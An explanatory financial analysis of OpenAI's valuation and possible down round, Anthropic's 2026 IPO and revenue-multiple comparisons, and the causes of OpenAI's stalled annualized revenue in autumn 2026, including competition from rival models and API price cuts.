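Existing investors' gain between two rounds is the rise from the earlier round's post-money valuation to the later round's pre-money valuation, since these count roughly the same shares. OpenAI's March round had a post-money valuation of $852 billion, including the $122 billion invested in that round, so the March investors would have gained about 76% at the proposed $1.5 trillion. In a September article, Dina wrote that OpenAI's valuation would roughly double, comparing the $1.5 trillion with the March round's pre-money valuation of $730 billion.

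Even the right comparison of valuations only approximates the change in share price, because companies also issue shares to pay staff and buy other businesses. OpenAI's valuation rose by 47% between the March and November rounds, but its price per share rose by only 44%. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 1.24 billion shares after the March round and 1.26 billion in November.

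The price per share can also be misleading. It seems to have risen almost fifteenfold between December 2025 and March 2026, while the valuation rose by less than three-quarters. OpenAI probably merged every ten old shares into one, because the December figures imply about 10.6 billion shares and the pre-money figures for March imply about 1.06 billion. If so, the December price was equivalent to about $471 per current share, and the actual increase was 46%.

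### Prices for existing shares

Shareholders in a private company can sometimes sell to other investors, usually with the company's permission. The company gets no money from these trades, but they help show whether the price it negotiates for new shares is reasonable. Forge estimates OpenAI's share price from these trades, offers to buy and sell, and the latest funding round. On August 28 its estimate was $721.85 a share, or $894 billion for the company, 5% above the March price. By October 13 the estimate had risen to $954.70 a share, or $1.18 trillion.

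This supports a price not far below the one that investors paid in November. But the estimate comes from a model, and Forge warns that it may be based on very few trades. The estimate was the same in mid-July and mid-September, then jumped by 32% within a month, just after the press reported an offer at $1.2 trillion. It probably reflected the negotiations at least as much as it provided independent evidence about them. Both estimates also predate OpenAI's cut to its asking price and the start of trading in Anthropic's shares. A series of actual sale prices from late November would be much more informative.

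### Would an IPO at $1 trillion be a down round?

An IPO at $1 trillion would be 20% below the $1.25 trillion valuation at which investors bought in the first close, and about 17% above OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. It would be OpenAI's first down round, since its valuation rose in every earlier round that Forge lists.

At a valuation of $1 trillion, the losses would fall on a small group. Each share would be worth about $794, assuming 1.26 billion shares and no new money. The November investors would be down $2.2 billion on their $11 billion. The shares that OpenAI sold in March for $122 billion would be worth about $141 billion. Buyers of new shares in 2026 paid an average of about $706 a share, so as a group they would break even at a valuation of about $889 billion.

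These figures change if the IPO valuation includes the money raised in the IPO, as the market value reported after a listing does. The table assumes that OpenAI sells $60 billion of new shares.

| IPO valuation | Includes the new $60 billion? | Price per share | Compared with March | Compared with November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 trillion | No | $1,032 | +50% | +4% |
| $1.3 trillion | Yes | $984 | +43% | −1% |
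| $1 trillion | No | $794 | +15% | −20% |
| $1 trillion | Yes | $746 | +8% | −25% |
| $900 billion | No | $714 | +4% | −28% |
| $900 billion | Yes | $667 | −3% | −33% |

So OpenAI could go public at $1.3 trillion, a higher valuation than in November, and still have a very slight down round. The March investors' break-even point is also a little above $852 billion because OpenAI has issued more shares since March. It is about $866 billion before new money, or $926 billion with the $60 billion included. At a $900 billion valuation, they would therefore gain if that figure excludes the new money and lose if it includes it. If OpenAI issues many more shares to staff before listing, these thresholds will rise further.

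The treatment of options, which exaggerated Square's fall, could cause an error in the other direction. If unexercised options made up 5% of OpenAI's 1.26 billion shares and were left out of the market value, an IPO at the November price would give a market value of about $1.19 trillion, before adding any money raised in the IPO. A headline could then report a $60 billion fall even though no investor had lost anything.

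The effect on existing investors depends largely on how far below $1.25 trillion the IPO values OpenAI. Pejic's "nowhere near" could mean $1 trillion, which would still leave the March investors with a gain, or $700 billion, which would leave nearly everyone who bought new shares in 2026 with a large loss. At $1 trillion, the damage would be mostly, but not entirely, to appearances. A fund that bought in March and revalued its shares at the November price would have to report a 20% fall, even though the shares would still be worth more than it paid.

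The March investors also have some protection if OpenAI is sold or closes. Forge lists a liquidation preference of one times the original investment, without participation, for the March shares and every earlier series of preferred stock. These terms are ordinary, so an unusually large preference probably did not inflate the March valuation. The list predates the November round and does not cover guarantees tied to an IPO.

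OpenAI may also never have been able to sell a large number of shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation. The first close covered less than 1% of the company, and OpenAI had wanted to raise almost three times as much. In March it sold about 14% of the company at a valuation of $852 billion. A $60 billion IPO would need far more buyers than the November round has found, so the March valuation may be the better guide to the price of a large sale, even though it is older and some of the March buyers were suppliers.

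A down round could also come before any IPO. Deutscher reported that OpenAI was still looking for up to $9 billion after the first close, and Kitson writes that some analysts think it may have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion. If it sold the remaining shares at a valuation of $1.1 trillion, the price would be about $873 a share, 12% less than the first investors in the round paid. To raise the $9 billion, OpenAI would have to issue only about 1.2 million more shares than at the earlier price, or 0.1% of the company, but IPO investors could then bargain from a lower, more recent price.

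## What did Anthropic's IPO do to the price of OpenAI?

Anthropic's IPO gave investors a public price to compare OpenAI with, but that price has moved so much that the resulting valuation depends heavily on the date used. At the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion based on Anthropic's IPO price, or about $1.28 trillion based on Anthropic's share price on December 4. Neither figure accounts for OpenAI's much larger losses.

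### The listing and the first two weeks

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The sale raised $81.34 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to a group that included Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia. Together, the two sales raised $107 billion for about 7% of the company.

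The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Pejic compares this with the $2 trillion that Anthropic was pursuing in September, but expectations had fallen well before the sale. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the range planned in November as $70 to $78 a share, which implies a valuation of $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion. The final valuation was above that range and far above the $965 billion of Anthropic's last private round, in May.

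Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. On Tuesday, November 24, they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, just below the offer price. A week later they had passed $110, and on December 4 they were at about $120, 45% above the offer price.

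Share price moves across the rest of the AI industry explain only some of this. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day, when the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD fell about 14% and 13% (Singh 2026, *Anthropic’s $83 IPO*). But the following Monday, AI-linked stocks rallied and Anthropic did not (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*). The cause of Tuesday's drop was unclear at the time.

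Investors take a fall below the offer price seriously because the banks running an IPO usually set that price below what they expect the market to pay. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) warned that a long slump could hurt private startups, but the slump was over within days. If anything, Anthropic had sold its shares too cheaply, since at the first day's closing price the 980 million shares would have raised about $14 billion more, and the private placement another $4.4 billion.

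### Was this a typical technology IPO?

Pejic says that shares in the typical technology IPO since 1980 jumped on the first day, slumped and then recovered strongly. The best figures for checking this come from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who has compiled data on more than 9,000 American IPOs.

Anthropic's 17% first-day rise was ordinary for a technology company. Technology shares rose by an average of 31.2% on their first day of trading between 1980 and 2025, according to Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), but the internet bubble of 1999 and 2000 inflates that average. Without those two years, it is about 20%.

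There is much less support for the slump and recovery. The return tables in Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2025) begin with the first six months, too long a period to show a dip and rebound within two weeks. Over those six months, the average share gained 5.1% from its first closing price. Companies that listed from 2000 onward lost 4.2%, then another 4.6% in the next six months. The table gives the results over three years.

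| IPOs from 1980 to 2023 | Average first-day return | Average return over the next three years | Compared with the stock market |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.9% | 19.4% | 20.2 points worse |
| Technology | 31.2% | 21.8% | 12.6 points worse |
| Technology, without 1999 and 2000 | 19.8% | 42.3% | 5.1 points worse |
| Technology with sales above $100 million, without 1999 and 2000 | 19.6% | 53.1% | 13.7 points better |

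A few big winners pull these averages up. About 59% of the companies that listed between 1975 and 2020 were at or below their first closing price three years later, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the median IPO loses about 26% over that time. So the most common pattern is a jump followed by a decline. Companies with sales above $100 million did better, but 47% of them still failed to gain.

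The biggest IPOs have a worse record. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) reports that 11 of the 15 largest in the United States since 2006 were trading below their offer price after a year. Fifteen companies are a small sample. Terrats is optimistic about Anthropic's shares and runs a company that builds on its models, and so deserves credit for including such an unflattering statistic.

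Employees and early investors usually have to wait some months after an IPO before they can sell, a restriction called a lockup. The price can drop when the lockup ends and many insiders sell at once. Ritter told Tully that Anthropic was unique in having a large number of insiders' shares with no lockup. Some insiders have probably already sold, which makes Anthropic's price after two weeks a little more informative than usual.

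OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Investors will then compare its valuation with Anthropic's at the time, and judging by the history of large IPOs, OpenAI has no reason to count on $120 a share.

### Valuing OpenAI from Anthropic's price

Investors often value a company without profits by looking at a similar company whose price they know. They divide the known company's valuation by its yearly revenue and apply the result, the revenue multiple, to the other company:

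OpenAI's value = OpenAI's revenue × (Anthropic's valuation / Anthropic's revenue)

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, so its $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times annualized revenue. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the same quarter, or $40 billion annualized. At the same multiple, it would be worth about $880 billion. By December 4, Anthropic's multiple had risen to about 32, at which OpenAI would be worth about $1.28 trillion.

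| Anthropic's share price | Anthropic's valuation | Multiple of revenue | OpenAI at the same multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | $1.50 trillion | 22 | $882 billion |
| $97.17 (close, November 19) | $1.76 trillion | 26 | $1.03 trillion |
| $81.91 (close, November 24) | $1.48 trillion | 22 | $871 billion |
| About $120 (December 4) | $2.18 trillion | 32 | $1.28 trillion |

Under this method, each $1 increase in Anthropic's share price adds about $10.6 billion to OpenAI's value. OpenAI would be worth its $1.25 trillion target at an Anthropic share price of about $118, and its March valuation of $852 billion at about $80. Anthropic's shares have traded both above $118 and below $80 in little more than two weeks on the market.

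The method also assumes that a dollar of revenue is worth the same at both companies. Judging by growth, that was reasonable in the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% and OpenAI's by roughly 50%, but it is less reasonable now that OpenAI's growth has stalled. Using the $50 billion of annualized revenue that the Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI in November would raise all the results by a quarter, but a fair comparison would also need a November figure for Anthropic.

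The comparison also depends on how Anthropic's shares are counted. The $1.5 trillion valuation is "fully diluted", which means it includes shares that do not exist yet, such as those that employees can get by exercising options. It implies about 18.1 billion shares. But Faisal cites a market value of $999.5 billion, from Dow Jones Market Data, when the shares were at their lowest, which implies only about 13.2 billion shares. On the smaller count, Anthropic's multiple at the offer price was 16, and OpenAI would be worth about $645 billion. The fully diluted figure is probably the right one, because private valuations such as OpenAI's normally count options too.

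### The 24-fold loss

OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026). OpenAI's loss was 23.8 times as large, so Pejic's "24 times" is correct. Anthropic's figure comes from its filing and OpenAI's from the press.

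The ratio is a poor measure of how much worse OpenAI's finances are, because Anthropic nearly broke even. Small changes in Anthropic's costs, which were about $17.6 billion, would have changed the ratio greatly even with OpenAI's loss fixed at $13.5 billion. If those costs had been 2% higher, Anthropic would have lost $918 million and the ratio would have been 15. If they had been 3% lower, it would have lost about $40 million and the ratio would have been well over 300. With costs slightly lower still, Anthropic would have made a profit, as it did in the second quarter, and the ratio would have been meaningless.

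Losses as a share of revenue are more useful because small changes in Anthropic's costs hardly affect the comparison. OpenAI lost 135% of its revenue and Anthropic about 3%, which means OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar it took in and Anthropic spent about $1.03. The gap is also very large by this measure.

Operating loss is a better measure of how the businesses are doing than net loss, which includes items outside the running of the business. Anthropic's net loss was $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it a one-off charge, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Ishtiaque (2026), in *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss*, gives $80.7 billion for the first half, which leaves about $23 billion for the third quarter. That is more than OpenAI's operating loss, but comparing the two would be unfair to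 Anthropic, because a one-off charge does not recur each time it serves a customer.

There is no standard way to turn a loss into a discount. One approach is to assume that OpenAI will eventually be as profitable as Anthropic and subtract its losses until then. At the third-quarter rate it loses $54 billion a year, so two more years would cost $108 billion. An investor who doubts that OpenAI will ever catch up would want a larger discount, perhaps the "very heavy" one that Pejic expects. Pejic doesn't give a number, so the table uses 20% and 40% as examples.

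| Anthropic price used | No discount | Two years of losses subtracted | 20% discount | 40% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $882 billion | $774 billion | $706 billion | $529 billion |
| About $120 (December 4) | $1.28 trillion | $1.17 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $768 billion |

Every discounted figure is below $1.25 trillion, so the comparison supports Pejic on this point. It would support him even without a discount for losses, because IPO buyers expect to pay less than the later market price. If OpenAI's shares were to trade at a $1.28 trillion valuation, and its banks left room for the same 17% first-day rise that Anthropic had, the offer price would value the company at about $1.09 trillion, which is below the November price.

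It is less certain that the result would be "nowhere near" the target. Based on Anthropic's December 4 price, investors would have to discount OpenAI by a third to bring it down to its March valuation, but based on the offer price, a discount of less than 4% would be enough.

### Has the listing hurt OpenAI?

One investor called OpenAI the IPO's "biggest loser", and there is a good argument for this view that doesn't depend on multiples. Until November, anyone who wanted to own part of a company that mainly develops AI models had few choices, and OpenAI was the best known. Now a fund can study Anthropic's audited accounts and buy or sell its shares on any trading day. OpenAI's private shares are harder to sell, and its investors see less of its finances. OpenAI has to compensate them for this, most obviously with a lower price.

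Altman, by contrast, told the news site Semafor in the week of the listing that investors want far more AI shares than they can get, according to Stan. If so, Anthropic's sale would leave plenty of buyers for OpenAI. Altman has an obvious interest in saying this, and OpenAI's slow funding round suggests that demand is limited at the price he is asking. But Anthropic's shares recovered quickly even though investors had just put $107 billion into the company, which gives his claim some support.

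No sale of OpenAI shares so far shows whether Anthropic's IPO changed their price, or by how much. Investors paid $992.06 a share on November 6, nearly two weeks before the IPO, and OpenAI has not announced a new price since. The IPO may have made investors more reluctant to buy.

Some of the pressure on both companies also comes from market and political conditions that would make an OpenAI listing harder even if Anthropic had stayed private. AI stocks had been falling since October, when OpenAI cut its target from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's expected valuation fell by more than a quarter, from $2 trillion in September to the top of its planned price range. According to Stan, worries about AI had pushed the major US stock indexes to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed. Asian markets fell by up to 4% the next morning. Pejic adds that interest rates have risen since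 OpenAI filed for its IPO in June, and that political opposition to AI is growing. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress next year, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had already written to Amodei to warn that Anthropic's IPO could make the financial system riskier.

The filing that made Anthropic easier to buy also showed its weaknesses. Nearly a quarter of its revenue comes from two customers, and many of its top customers have no long-term contracts, as Terrats notes. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses. In October, investors and analysts told Forlini that OpenAI might compare well with Anthropic on two points.

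The first was growth. Anthropic's revenue had risen by 144% in the second quarter but only 47% in the third, while OpenAI's growth seemed to be accelerating. This advantage lasted about a month, until the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had hardly changed since September.

They also pointed to OpenAI's consumer business. Aman Verjee of Practical Venture Capital cited its strong brand, and Jonathan Tower of the venture firm Catapult thought the brand could lead to higher profit margins. OpenAI said in October that 100,000 advertisers had signed up to reach ChatGPT's users. This argument has held up better, but it is about future margins, and investors couldn't check it until OpenAI's present margins had improved a great deal. Tower also worried about the whole industry, and thought investors were confusing the size of the AI opportunity with the profits of the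 companies pursuing it.

The market's reaction on December 4 suggests that investors distinguish between the two companies. The report on OpenAI's revenue hurt many AI-related stocks, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. Nvidia fell 8%, partly because of its chief executive's Senate hearing the day before. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat, according to Forlini. They should have fallen too if investors saw OpenAI's trouble as a sign of weak demand for AI. Investors may have thought that OpenAI was losing customers to Anthropic, in which case Anthropic's high price gives them little reason to pay more for OpenAI. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be careful with the $1.28 trillion figure.

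### Can anyone price these companies?

When Anthropic's shares fell below $83, one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", meaning that the market had finally found their true value. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive. Ten days later the shares were 47% above that Tuesday's close. Anthropic's business could hardly have changed that much in ten days, so at least one of the two prices was probably badly wrong.

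Professional investors admit that AI companies are hard to price. At a Fortune conference on December 7, Jill Chase of CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, argued that very predictable revenue is no longer possible when the technology changes so fast, and that public investors will have to adapt. Ashley MacNeill of Vista Equity Partners, who spent 12 years taking technology companies public at Morgan Stanley, interrupted to complain about a company that promises to cure cancer but "can't figure out how to price its IPO". She thinks a successful listing needs a predictable business above all (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Wall Street still can't price AI*).

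Past IPOs offer little guidance. The median technology company in Ritter's data went public at 6.2 times its revenue over the previous 12 months. Anthropic's growth rates imply revenue of about $35 billion over its last four quarters, so its offer price valued it at about 31 times revenue. This calculation uses the smaller share count, which excludes options, because Ritter excludes them too. The median in 2000, at the end of the internet bubble, was 31.7, but most companies that went public then were tiny by comparison, with median sales of about $12 million. Anthropic's high multiple doesn't prove that it is overpriced, but it does mean that the price depends on many years of future growth.

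Nizar Tarhuni of the data company PitchBook explained at the conference why this makes investors nervous. In theory, a company is worth all the cash it will ever produce, with a deduction for the wait. Analysts forecast the cash year by year for perhaps a decade and then estimate everything after that in one step, as the "terminal value". A common formula is:

terminal value = next year's cash / (r − g)

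Here r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the rate at which the cash will grow from then on. If r is 10% and g is 4%, the terminal value is about 17 times the next year's cash. If g is 5%, it is 20 times, or 20% more. According to Tarhuni, AI investors have to place 80% of a company's present value in the terminal value. With that share, one more percentage point of growth in the distant future raises the value of the whole company by 16%, or $200 billion for a company worth $1.25 trillion.

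Tarhuni thinks investors can accept this uncertainty at Anthropic because it is growing like a young startup despite its size, so they can rely more on the cash they expect in the second and third years. OpenAI could make the same case in the third quarter, when its revenue was growing just as fast.

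## Why did OpenAI's revenue stall in the autumn of 2026?

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same at the end of November. Anthropic and Google matched OpenAI's September model within weeks, while OpenAI had nothing stronger to sell. This explains the stall better than GPT-6.2, which press reports mostly blame but which came out only on November 17, nearly seven weeks into the almost nine-week period. The September figure may also have been unusually high, which would make the stall look more sudden than it was.

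### A strong quarter and two flat months

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, and was nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Second-quarter growth had been only 18%. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery to demand for newer models and business products. Bloomberg also credits aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own.

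Growth then stopped, and the Wall Street Journal reported on December 3 that neither consumers nor businesses had since raised their spending as much as OpenAI expected. Several people told the Journal that revenue was flat, but only one said it was 20% below OpenAI's plan (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*).

That one person's number is consistent with an earlier leak. If $50 billion is 20% below plan, the plan for the end of November was $62.5 billion. Reaching that from $50 billion in two months required revenue to grow by about 12% a month, and a third month at that pace would have brought it to about $70 billion by the end of December. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), the press reported in October that OpenAI expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Rao (2026) described such a target as an attempt to reassure investors in *OpenAI tries to reassure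 investors with annualized revenue target*.

### What annualized revenue measures

Companies often annualize revenue by multiplying one month's sales by 12. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story on KSL, notes that analysts consider the measure "sometimes misleading". When sales are growing fast, the result depends on the period chosen. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $40 billion, but its annualized rate at the end of the quarter was $50 billion because sales were much higher in September than in July.

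OpenAI's own method is apparently more complicated. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, the company adds the money from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of customers' usage spending based on recent data. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it does the calculation. The length of the "recent" period matters because usage can jump when a new model comes out and fall once people have tried it.

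Suppose a company normally earns $30 billion a year from subscriptions and $16 billion from usage. A new model raises usage by a quarter for a few weeks. If the company projects its annual revenue from those weeks, it will report $50 billion, although its normal rate is $46 billion. If the underlying business then grows by 9% over two months while the temporary rise in usage fades, the company will report $50 billion again, and growth will appear to have stopped.

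Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. GPT-6 came out in September and was popular, so the end-of-September figure reflects the model's first weeks on sale. The growth needed to reach that figure also looks too fast to last. If September's revenue was one-twelfth of $50 billion and the quarter's total was $10 billion, steady growth would have had to be about 28% a month, which would multiply revenue almost nineteenfold in a year. Some slowdown after September was therefore likely whatever OpenAI's rivals did. But OpenAI had its sales data when it planned for growth of 12% a month, so a launch surge alone does not explain the shortfall.

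### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

The drop of nearly $20 billion that had shaken investors' trust concerned OpenAI's annualized revenue for September. The company first indicated that it was approaching $70 billion, and then gave a figure of almost $50 billion, which the Financial Times reported on October 8. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) was one of many headlines about the gap. (Kitson dates the lower figure to September, but the reports of it began in October.)

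The treatment of partner sales had changed, but OpenAI's sales had not fallen. Partner sales are those made through companies such as cloud providers, which offer OpenAI's models to their own customers. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods using the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. If the provider keeps $16, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and OpenAI's gives $84, but the AI company is left with $84 either way. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

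Investors wanted a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's, so OpenAI "grossed up" its revenue to $70 billion by adding its partners' share. OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion by its usual method.

The adjustment is surprisingly large. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16%, a $20 billion gap would require $125 billion a year in sales through them, far more than OpenAI's total. So its partners must keep a much larger share. If OpenAI received only a fifth of what those customers paid, partner sales of $25 billion would be enough. Reuters gives a slightly different account, in which OpenAI leaves out sales through cloud partners entirely, and its source said only that the comparison with Anthropic "mainly" explained the gap. Mills's version seems more likely, since a company is unlikely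 to leave out money it had received.

The choice of method changes how far OpenAI appears to trail Anthropic. Adding the partners' share to OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, in the same proportion as in September, gives $14 billion, or 82% of Anthropic's instead of 59%. The alternative is to subtract the partners' cut from Anthropic's revenue, about half of which came through cloud partners last year. A 16% cut on the same share of its third-quarter revenue would reduce the total from $17 billion to about $15.6 billion, and OpenAI's unadjusted revenue would be 64% of that. The 64% figure is more useful to an investor than the 82%, because neither company can spend money that a cloud provider keeps.

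The figure of $70 billion can refer to either OpenAI's annualized revenue for September, calculated by Anthropic's method, or OpenAI's target for December, calculated by its own method. Parekh's estimate of $70 billion in late November was probably the September figure. That would explain why he judged the two companies nearly level, since Anthropic's annualized revenue was $71 billion at the start of October.

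The episode hurt OpenAI, despite its innocent explanation, because it came while the company was asking investors for $30 billion. Revenue was flat when measured by a consistent method, but anyone who compares the $70 billion for September with the $50 billion for November will think it collapsed.

### What a flat rate means for OpenAI's revenue

If OpenAI's annualized revenue stays at $50 billion through December, it will take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter. That is 25% more than in the third quarter, but the increase comes entirely from growth before the end of September. The table shows estimated revenue for each month, assuming steady growth from July to September and, in the last column, steady growth toward $70 billion.

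| Month | Flat after September | On OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| July | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| August | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| September | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| October | $4.2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| November | $4.2 billion | $5.2 billion |
| December | $4.2 billion | $5.8 billion |
| **Fourth quarter** | **$12.5 billion** | **$15.7 billion** |

OpenAI could therefore announce respectable quarterly growth in the new year even if its business had stopped growing. At a flat rate, revenue in the first quarter of 2027 would again be $12.5 billion, and quarterly growth would be zero.

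The fourth-quarter stall has little effect on OpenAI's revenue for 2026 as a whole. Revenue grew 18% in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first. Adding $10 billion for the third quarter and $12.5 billion for the fourth gives $34.9 billion, almost the same as the $35 billion that OpenAI now forecasts for the year. Either the company made this forecast after growth had stopped, or it had already allowed for a slowdown.

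To meet its forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027, OpenAI would have to grow by about 11% every month of the year, starting from an annualized $50 billion in December 2026 and reaching about $175 billion by the end of 2027. If revenue stayed flat until the end of March, it would have to grow by nearly 18% a month for the remaining nine months. OpenAI planned for growth of about 12% a month this autumn, but revenue did not grow, so a few more flat months would make the 2027 forecast very hard to believe.

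### Was GPT-6.2 to blame?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in two versions, the large Astra and the cheaper Sol. The first complaints came from people who had tried them before release. The developer Theo Browne published a long letter he had sent to OpenAI during testing, with a title saying he hated GPT-6.2 Astra. He preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was impressed by the new model's ability to operate a computer. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur and investor, said he had never given a model a bad review before, but that these two were almost unusable for really complex work.

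Opinion had not improved much ten days later. Most of the user reactions collected in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) were negative. Mowshowitz thinks the model can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. Altman had partly conceded this on release day, writing that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

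GPT-6.2 Astra did much better in tests than in reviews. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it five points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It also led tests of building 3D scenes and planning for robots. But on coding agent tests, it scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier, according to Huxiu. Customers who mainly wanted help with code had little reason to spend more, which may explain the weaker reviews.

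The best evidence that the model sold poorly comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use models from many companies. Huxiu cites estimates by the tracking site 06.ai that GPT-6.2 Astra received 5.9% of spending on OpenRouter in the week to December 3, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its release. The new model costs 20% less, but that explains only a little of the drop, because the same usage at the old price would have given it about 7.3%. Even if customers paid half as much for the same work as before, paying the old amount would have raised its share to only about 11%.

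Some customers who bought GPT-6 Astra in September may have switched to GPT-6.2 Sol in November, since Sol performs about as well as Astra did at roughly 15% of the cost per task. The 5.9% doesn't include Sol, so if they did switch, the figure overstates how many customers OpenAI lost, but not how much revenue.

OpenAI's fall from 23.9% to 5.9% on OpenRouter doesn't mean that its sales to developers fell by three-quarters, because OpenRouter is an unusual part of the market. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the service's spending figures do not measure a company's total revenue, and they leave out ChatGPT subscriptions. Chinese models handled more than half of the text that passed through OpenRouter in the week to November 22 (Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*), which suggests that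 many of its users care a great deal about price. They can also change models in minutes, while a large company with a contract cannot.

The timing is the main reason to doubt that GPT-6.2 caused the stall. The model came out 48 days into the 61-day period between the end of September and the end of November. OpenAI's plan called for annualized revenue of nearly $60 billion by its release. If revenue was still at $50 billion, more than three-quarters of the eventual shortfall existed before anyone could buy GPT-6.2.

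GPT-6.2 probably failed to restart growth, contrary to OpenAI's hopes. The Journal's sources may have meant no more than this, since in Forlini's account the model was only "at least partially to blame". Revenue could instead have risen in October and fallen back after November 17, but a fall of that size within two weeks is unlikely, because most subscribers pay by the month and few would cancel so quickly over a model they could choose not to use. A revenue figure for the end of October would settle the question.

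### What changed in October

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it tied with Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude Fable 5.1, on Artificial Analysis' overall index and cost only 40% as much per task. OpenRouter users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in about two and a half years, according to PlayGround.ru's *GPT-6 Astra помогла OpenAI впервые за 2,5 года обойти Anthropic*.

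The advantage lasted 19 days, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which did most tasks about as well as Fable 5.1 at 40% of its API price. Anthropic now offered the kind of discount that had attracted customers to OpenAI. In its fourth week, Opus 5.5 alone took 33.4% of spending on OpenRouter, well above GPT-6 Astra's peak. Google, which had not had a competitive top model for some time, released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's API price. By the end of November, OpenRouter customers were spending more on Google's models than on Anthropic's.

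These releases fit the timing of the stall far better than GPT-6.2 does. Customers also appear to have kept buying AI. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, while OpenAI's apparently barely grew. Some of Anthropic's new revenue would probably have gone to OpenAI if Opus 5.5 had come out later.

Consumers also spent less than OpenAI had expected, but competition on the API explains this less well. Few people cancel a ChatGPT subscription because a developer tool has become cheaper. The subscription's flat monthly price may instead be what limits consumer revenue. As Huxiu observes, someone who pays $20 a month and starts using ChatGPT twice as much still pays $20. The extra use also raises OpenAI's costs.

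### Lower prices

OpenAI has cut its own prices as well. API customers pay by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, compares the prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 | Not given |
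| GPT-6 Sol, 6.1 Sol and 6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | Not given |

Cached input is text that the model has already processed and has to read again, which happens constantly when an agent works on one task for hours. Suppose such a session uses 10 million tokens of cached input, half a million of new input and 200,000 of output. It would have cost $25 with GPT-6 Astra and costs $16 with GPT-6.2 Astra, 36% less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also says that the new models get better results with fewer output tokens, which lowers the bill further.

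A price cut raises revenue only if customers buy enough extra to more than offset the lower price. When OpenAI halved the price of Sol, customers had to use twice as many tokens to keep revenue level. A customer who replaces GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Sol, at 15% of the cost per task, would have to run almost seven times as many tasks for OpenAI to earn the same revenue.
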